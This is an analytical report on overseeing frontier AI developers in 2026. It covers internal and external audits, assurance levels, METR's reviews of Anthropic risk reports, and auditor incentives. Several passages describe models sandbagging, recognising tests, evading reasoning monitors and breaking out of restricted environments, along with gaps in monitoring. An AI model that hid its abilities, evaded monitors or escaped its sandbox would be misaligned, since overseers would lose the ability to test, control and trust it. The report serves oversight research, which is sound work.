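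The episode also exposed a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and the frontier training runs it considered most dangerous, not every run in which a model could use tools. Under the new system, detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

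This rule gives safety staff more power over a training run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release, because the activity stops unless someone can justify continuing, and nobody has to persuade the chief executive first. But the process is slow if a model is already inside someone else's network. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so about an hour could pass before a halt.

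By November OpenAI had tightened the arrangements again. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that training now takes place offline, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, and that an order to stop a research workload takes effect within 35 seconds. The automatic halt is the more important change, because the 35-second stop only helps once someone has decided to order it.

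OpenAI also wants to move the main safety decision earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day before the accord, argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI regards a full safety case as an aspiration for now, and was still working on a framework to put the idea into practice. If it succeeds, the people who run dangerous experiments will have to argue that an experiment is safe before they start it, when stopping is easiest.

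### What internal audit would add

Everyone below the board in OpenAI's chain works for management. Most directors are part-time and learn what executives choose to tell them. Schuett argues that internal audit would give them a second source of information. The head of internal audit tells the board how reliable the chief risk officer's assessment of the risk is.

He suggests that auditors look for capabilities the company never tested for, tests that predict real-world behaviour badly, and models that deliberately do badly on tests. The people who run tests during training may also play down a worrying result, because they often built the model and want to see it released. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff interpret results and question convenient conclusions. They could also check whether the company follows the purpose of its safety framework or only meets its formal requirements,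 a serious possibility when an honest answer might mean an expensive pause.

Schuett also thinks whistleblowers could go to internal audit, because an auditor could take an engineer's warning to the board without sending sensitive details outside the company.

An audit might have caught OpenAI's monitoring gap early. The auditor would have needed to compare a list of all runs in which a model could use tools with a list of the runs being monitored. That takes persistence and access, but little knowledge of machine learning. Even if an audit had found the gap, management might not have paid to close it before the Hugging Face attack.

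Schuett concedes three drawbacks, one of which is that audit can delay a model's release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors could plausibly have found flaws that took weeks or months more to correct. He argues that such a delay can also serve the company, citing the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors were reacting to a visible error, and a hidden weakness in a biosecurity test would not have moved the price.

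Management can also capture the internal auditors. The auditors formally report to the board, but executives often find informal ways to influence them, which is one reason to have external auditors as well. The results also depend on who the auditors are, since very few people know both auditing and frontier AI. A company could train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and Schuett recommends a mixture.

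He left open how a company should set up the function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) breaks that question into scope, staffing, frequency and access.

An audit can cover the model, the systems around it, and how people make decisions. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it is expensive, delays releases and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. An audit of systems such as access controls and monitoring stays valid longer and can use established methods from cybersecurity. An audit of decision-making is the cheapest and stays valid longest, but it is also the easiest for a company to pass with paperwork. Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but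 had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Given OpenAI's experience, the systems around the model look like the best place to start.

A company can staff its internal audit with employees or hire an outside firm. Employees know the company and can see secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs sensitive information and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary. The arrangement can also change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

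Deciding how often to audit is harder, because frontier AI changes faster than the industries that developed these methods. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover one release in three. More frequent audits take up the time of the safety staff who should be fixing faults, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest areas and the aftermath of incidents. A rapid one-off review takes six to eight weeks, three times as long as OpenAI's August pause. Automated auditing would be quicker, but someone would have to audit the automated tools too.

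The conclusions an auditor can support depend on the access they have. Organisation charts and policies show what a company intends. Written procedures show whether a control could work, and interviews and incident records show whether people use it. Auditors need logs, test results and sometimes the model itself to find out whether a technical control works. This last group is also the most dangerous to leak, because someone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run it without safeguards.

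A company can limit the danger without refusing access altogether. OpenAI gave the evaluator Apollo Research access to the private reasoning of two models, for a limited time and at a limited rate, to look for signs of scheming. If the company still withholds essential evidence, the paper advises auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain how the restriction affects their conclusions. That rule would be worth adopting under the accord.

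### Which companies have one now?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have an internal audit function that examines its frontier safety work and reports to the board. Schuett found none in 2024, though he relied on public information and a company might have one it does not disclose. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The framework scores are consistent with this, although five of the twelve companies got some credit for mentioning internal audit.

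Some existing bodies come close to providing internal audit of AI safety. Large listed companies such as Alphabet have corporate audit departments, but a department that examines accounts and ordinary business controls may never look at a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic has a team whose job is to demonstrate how the company's alignment methods could fail, and in 2025 this team reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The team has technical skill that most auditors lack, but to become internal audit it would need a mandate over the company's controls in general and a reporting line to the directors.

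The checking teams due by 31 December could fill the gap at the six companies that signed the accord, but only if the teams report to the board rather than to management.

### Safety work under commercial pressure

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

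The team did research and had no say over releases, so its closure removed no formal check. The case reveals more about resources. It is easy to verify from inside the company whether a promise of computing power is being kept, and an internal auditor could have told the board every quarter how much the team had received. Nobody had that role, so the public learned of the problem when the team's leader gave up and left.

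A similar case in 2026 is less clear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, and OpenAI says it still exists. A reorganisation need not weaken the work, and the company did identify Astra's capabilities a few weeks later. But outsiders currently cannot even establish whether a company's main safety testing team exists, which is one reason to have an auditor who can.

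The pressure led Anthropic to change its rules. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional form of that commitment. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic offered more disclosure instead, including regular risk reports, one of which METR has since reviewed.

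The argument is serious because a company that stops alone may lose its influence over the others, and a promise that its leaders no longer intend to keep misleads the public. But a commitment to pause was supposed to withstand competition. If a company can withdraw the commitment when competition makes it hard to keep, regulators and customers should never have given it much weight. Anthropic's own rules also required the board to approve the change, so the next layer of governance did not prevent it.

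The two companies then appeared to switch positions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, so a late model could have cost either of them a lot of money. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

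Amodei said no incident had forced the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The delay is modest, but it is one of the few measures that deal directly with internal use, and it gives staff time to find faults before the model is used to help build its successor.

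Voluntary restraint of this kind has some value, especially from a company that had just removed the obligation. But it is a poor test of the safety teams, because the leadership at both companies wanted the pause or at least accepted it. Neither case shows what happens when the safety staff want to stop but the chief executive wants to continue.

The effect on the wider race may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate excludes the value of Anthropic's security work during the delay, which could be considerable if it prevents a theft or an escape.

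## What external auditors examine and how much they can confirm

Almost everything the public knows about a company's safety work comes from the company itself. An external auditor is supposed to give outsiders an independent reason to believe the company's claims, but the strength of that reason depends on what the auditor saw. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* describes audits ranging from shallow tests of the public product to reviews that draw on training data and internal documents, and a company could call either one an external audit.

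### Three kinds of work called an audit

In model testing, outsiders give the model tasks and study its answers. They need access through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. They learn more if the company also provides versions with the safeguards switched off, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. Each test covers one model under one set of settings, so testers cannot find out whether the company's staff are using a more capable model with fewer restrictions.

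Some companies now write risk reports arguing that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In a report review, outside reviewers judge whether the evidence supports that conclusion. They need the full text, including anything the company withholds from the public, and ideally should also see the raw results and question the staff who produced them. The review can expose a weak argument, but it may not uncover an unfavorable result that the company left out.

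An audit of the whole organisation examines whether the company does what it says across all its models, computers and decisions. Auditors need logs, incident records, minutes of release decisions, figures on computing use, and interviews across several teams. In the invented biosecurity case, the auditor needed this access to discover the checker's habit of signing off on summaries.

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Assessments were usually one-off and done under confidential contracts, and they covered little of how a company made decisions. Companies sometimes published accounts of the assessments without naming the evaluators.

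### Why audit the company as well as the model?

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They say no auditing yet meets this definition. Some of the paper's 48 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that assess AI companies, so the paper is partly an argument for more of their own work. They nevertheless openly acknowledge that a cheap audit can establish little.

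The paper proposes that auditors cover four kinds of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks. The second is unintended behaviour, such as a model escaping human control. The third is poor information security, which could let someone steal a model or tamper with it. The fourth is harm that develops as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, the auditor checks the company's claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The paper leaves out broader effects, such as economic upheaval, because no single company's actions account for them.

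The main argument for looking at the whole company is that an auditor can be right about the thing examined and wrong about the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe what customers use.
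- Every component passes its own test, but the assembled system is unsafe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still carry it out in pieces when it works as an agent.
- The public interface is secure, but the computers that store the model are not.

To avoid these errors, auditors should examine models and the software around them, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be conducting a training run it has not disclosed, or may not know what its own staff are doing.

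Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, holding a special review after a new release or a serious incident, and using automated monitoring for anything that changes faster. A finding would lapse when an assumption behind it stopped being true. The deadlines the six companies agreed to in December include no schedule for repeating an audit.

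### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper's most useful proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors take more of the company's statements on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | API tests of several versions of one system; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Obvious dangerous capabilities; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
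| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across teams | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
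| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. In one of the paper's sample conclusions, an auditor who evaluated a system through an API for three weeks found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence, and could report that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The AAL-2 report is much more useful to a director, who can read the procedure but cannot easily tell whether anyone followed it.

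AAL-3 would satisfy most people, but not a determined sceptic who thought the company would exploit any chance to deceive. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 to convince such sceptics and modelled it on arms-control verification. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even that would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models, so cost is a weak reason to stop at AAL-1.

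The paper places the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommends that level as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimates that AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. By the paper's own account, an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. A company could therefore keep a promise to hire an "external auditor" with work that might not count as an audit in accounting.

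METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued in the report that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and other internal materials, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff.

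### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a company claims that its monitoring would catch sabotage by its model, such as quietly weakening a security check while working as a programmer. The company's evidence is that its monitors caught 95 of 100 attempts that its staff staged.

An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks checking the company's monitoring claim. The auditor reads a description of the monitoring, interviews the person in charge and sees a summary of the 100 staged attempts. API access helps little, because these monitors watch the company's internal use of the model. The auditor can conclude that the documents are consistent with the claim and that nothing obvious is missing, but cannot tell whether the attempts were too easy, whether the company left out a harder set it had tried first, or whether the monitors cover every system.

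Such an audit would probably have missed OpenAI's monitoring gap, because a document describing the company's monitors could have been accurate without listing every run that needed them.

An AAL-4 audit would supply that list. Several independent teams could use tamper-evident records to account for the company's computing power and confirm that monitors covered every relevant run and were never switched off. The teams would also stage their own attempts and attack the monitoring system directly. If the monitors caught all of 300 new attempts, the auditors could dismiss the concern that the company had exaggerated.

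Auditors still could not confirm the claim as worded. Monitoring that catches 300 out of 300 staged attempts could still miss about 1% of attempts, at the usual 95% confidence level, and a model that makes thousands of changes to code gets many chances. The 1% also applies only to sabotage that resembles the staged attempts. The assurance levels mainly measure how far the auditor has to trust the company, and an honest company can be wrong about its model. At AAL-4, an auditor could confirm only that the monitoring covers these systems and catches these kinds of sabotage at about this rate.

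### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026, 186 pages) makes a much broader argument than that, and METR's review of the section is the fullest example of how an outsider can examine such an argument. The section considers whether a model with aims its developer did not intend could cause a catastrophe while working in a high-stakes setting, including at Anthropic. It mostly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a second model identified only as "Model 2".

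Anthropic's case has eight main claims, most of them about the models' abilities, their aims or the protections around them. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all contexts without the company knowing. It thinks its safeguards would be "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is hidden and appears in all contexts.

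Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes material missing from the public one, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR says it made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion.

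Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. This makes their agreement much less reassuring than it sounds. Limited capability is a less durable reason than strong safeguards would have been, because each more capable model that Anthropic builds weakens it.

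Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher level of risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if the same methods would have produced it when the risk was higher. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic's conclusion and still think that Anthropic had not shown it.

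Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the company had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since a description of how a monitor fails could help someone evade it. But outsiders cannot tell from a redaction whether the hidden passage is reassuring or alarming, so someone independent has to read it.

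Unlike an AAL-1 audit, the review had no access to the model for testing. It still produced a finding that no one could have reached without the internal report. Anthropic deserves part of the credit, because it wrote that report candidly enough to undermine its own case. A reviewer who has only a company's report depends on that candour, and a company that expected a hostile review could write a less revealing report.

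### What deeper access bought

METR already had better terms for its next assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and equipment in the company's offices and can use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. The company can still require METR to redact some sensitive information.

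Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. Instead, evaluators can see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. The arrangement depends on the public trusting the evaluators, and it came under strain within three weeks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and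 could not discuss. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and outside experts who might have helped could not see it.

METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to prompt action while the risk is still low, and the finding about the threshold matters more for what Anthropic does next. Anthropic had updated this threshold since its previous risk report. METR can report that a model may have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic sets it and decides how to respond.

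Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of what they find as possible. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could challenge the interpretation, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. She thinks METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack came close to this standard, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

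The two METR assessments of autumn 2026 suggest that deeper audits make less of their evidence public. The lightweight review was published without redactions, while the deep one had most of its best evidence redacted. Two cases prove little, especially since a company's research methods are more commercially sensitive than most subjects. But if the pattern holds, giving auditors better access will leave the public relying more on their word. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, which would at least let someone with the power to act see the evidence.

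Cotra also doubts that auditing is the right model yet. She argues that companies' public claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk, so outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence. She is right about claims such as "the risk of misalignment is low", which METR could judge only by making a best guess. But auditors can already check many narrower claims, such as whether monitors cover every run and whether a company followed its own release procedure. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards to work. A sensible auditor in 2027 would both check specific claims and produce evidence, and would make clear which conclusions it had checked and which were judgements.

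### Other assessments in 2026

METR does not always endorse Anthropic's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's earlier report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR had seen additional non-public materials, including some from a previous review, and said in the original version of its review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was criticising the argument and did not find that the model was dangerous, but in either case the company has not yet given outside readers a good reason to be confident.

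Outside reviewers can also assess successive versions of a report. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the company to update the public text to match the later one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, says the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and redacted five passages from the public version. METR completed the February review in about a month.

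METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating outside human control. It covered whichever models the companies were using between 16 February and 16 March, so that the assessment would apply to the models staff actually used. In its June progress report, METR (2026) described part of the evidence, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The evidence also included a set of incidents in which agents knowingly went beyond what their users had intended. METR rated each incident by how far the agent had overreached and how deceptive it had been. Some agents had broken out of the restricted environments they were supposed to work in.

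OpenAI let METR stress-test its internal monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR announced on 22 October that this pilot test had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had greatly expanded the monitoring two months earlier. The result is the best evidence so far that outsiders can test a claim like "our monitoring would catch sabotage" as well as read about it. A failed test is also easier to interpret than a passed one, because it shows OpenAI specific weaknesses to repair.

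### Auditors hired under the accord

Anthropic linked its October announcement to the White House accord. It is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. It says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they assess. Deciding who pays the evaluators is a separate problem.

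This mixture is promising because nobody is an expert on everything from viruses to corporate procedure, but it could leave gaps. If METR examines misalignment and SecureBio examines biological risk, someone must still check whether the company follows its own rules, and the accord does not assign that job. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is particularly important because a test that can't be repeated can't show whether a company has improved.

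For the other five companies, the main public fact is the deadline of 31 December. The White House's list, which Stan reproduces, names no auditors. Readers will learn little from an auditor's name unless the announcement also states which systems the auditor may examine, for how long, whether the company can veto or redact the findings, and what level of assurance the auditor claims to offer.

### When a model recognises a test

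Even when an auditor has excellent access, a model may behave differently if it detects a test. It might follow the rules more carefully than usual, or it might deliberately do badly to seem less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. Financial auditors don't face this difficulty, because a company's accounts stay the same while someone inspects them.

Models' ability to recognise tests has become a practical concern. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document it published with the model in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

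When a model may know it is being tested, auditors can trust evidence of danger more than evidence of safety. A model can hide an ability, but it can't fake one it lacks. A working attack on a secure system shows that the model can produce one, whatever it believed about the situation, while a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't. Similarly, sabotage during a test is alarming even if the model suspected a test, but good behaviour might show only that it suspected one.

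This weakens METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic in October that the risk was low. METR relied on the models' limited capabilities, and hidden capabilities would undermine that reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges in the same list of limitations that its models might be better at acting covertly than it thinks. But METR's argument also draws on how models perform in the real world, where a model would have to hold back in months of ordinary work for many different users to hide a general ability. Hiding a narrow skill that nobody has reason to request would be much easier.

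Deeper access helps auditors detect sandbagging to some extent. At AAL-2, they should examine the model's inner workings for signs of it, and at AAL-3 they would study those workings much more thoroughly. Auditors can also use evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as access records, computing logs and the minutes of release decisions. These records can show that a developer skipped a required test even if the model behaves perfectly under examination, unless the model can tamper with them.

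Many auditors and monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but this source of evidence may be getting worse. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that, according to its tests before release, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If that continues, auditors may need more access each year to reach the same level of confidence.

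## Who pays, licenses and checks the auditors

An auditor who can find a fault may still have a reason not to report it. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. A company that dislikes the findings can hire someone else the next year without explaining why. Only six companies signed, so an auditor dropped by one of them loses a sixth of the possible clients under the accord, and the other five may be less willing to hire an auditor known to be strict.

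An auditor can favor the company it audits without lying. It can accept a slightly narrower scope, or write that a safeguard "could be strengthened" when a bolder reviewer would have written that it does not work. Each choice is defensible by itself, which makes the bias hard to prove.

An evaluator that takes no payment from AI companies is less dependent on them, but it still needs their permission to examine their models. A company can deny access to a critical evaluator as easily as it can stop paying one. As of 2025, METR's policy was to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it used free model access and computing credits.

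### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company picks and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which the plant hired and paid. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that these reports were unreliable, even though audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. An audit often cost less than the required measurements would have, so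 some auditors were presumably inventing the numbers.

The researchers randomly placed 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. That was nearly twice what the other plants reported paying, and enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

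Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but when the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% did. For 73% of plants, auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that could not dismiss them. The reform therefore changed how the same auditors behaved, rather than only attracting better ones.

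The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but seldom did so for small violations. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), covers a separate trial that increased government inspections from about two to four a year per plant. In the preliminary results, the extra inspections produced more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought that too many steps still separated an inspection from the threat of punishment.

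In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study.

### Would the same rules work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. They also warn that two years is too short to show whether the engineers doing the rechecks would eventually collude with the auditors. Anyone applying these changes to AI has to judge which ones suit a very different industry.

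Random assignment is the hardest part of Gujarat's scheme to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and an auditor needed only about a day at a plant in each of three seasons. Very few organisations can audit a frontier AI developer, and a serious audit takes months. These organisations also specialise in different risks, so a lottery might assign a biosecurity group to examine monitoring software. But random assignment probably mattered less than preventing plants from choosing or dismissing their auditors. A public body could match auditors to AI companies by expertise and fix each appointment for three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments like these when an auditor has to learn how a complicated client works. A company could fairly object to giving an outsider access to its model weights, so the public body could let it veto an auditor on specific security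 grounds.

Pooled fees would be easier. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which would pay every auditor at a rate set in advance. If a moderately deep audit costs about $1 million, one audit a year for each of six companies would cost only about $6 million in total. The rate must cover the work, because an underpaid auditor will save money by looking less closely.

Banning auditors from doing other business with the client addresses a conflict of interest that pooling audit fees would not. Accenture, one of the firms working with Anthropic on outside evaluation, also has a commercial partnership with it. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell services based on Claude. Such a firm could lose a lot of money if Claude failed an audit, even if it owned no shares in Anthropic. A strict ban would allow it to audit only other developers, which would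 further reduce the small number of qualified auditors.

Rechecks suit some AI audits better than others. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests, or recount the training runs that had monitors attached, and compare the results. It could not do this for a conclusion such as "the risk is low". Two people can compare readings from a smokestack, but *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Rechecks would therefore push auditors towards claims that a second team can test.

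Lawmakers favour public licensing over other remedies, but the Indian evidence supports it least. Gujarat certified its auditors throughout the period when they were filing false reports. The threat to withdraw a certificate was weak because the regulator had no independent readings to check the reports against. A licence can keep out unskilled auditors, but it does little to stop skilled ones from filing false reports to get hired again.

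Gujarat's regulator also had the power to close plants. If nobody with comparable power reads an AI audit, a more honest report may not change what the company does. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside assessment also needs measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix the problems assessors find.

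### California's two auditor laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. AB 1405 sets up a register for all AI auditors. SB 813 creates a higher status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors with proven expertise. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

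From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law must first register. Under the final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants must submit a list of the laws they audit against, any accreditations, their standard procedure, and a description of up to 500 words, but they do not have to pass an examination. Registered auditors must staff each audit with competent people and disclose in the report any important evidence or systems they could not see. This disclosure helps readers recognize a thin audit, but under the law the report goes only to the company.

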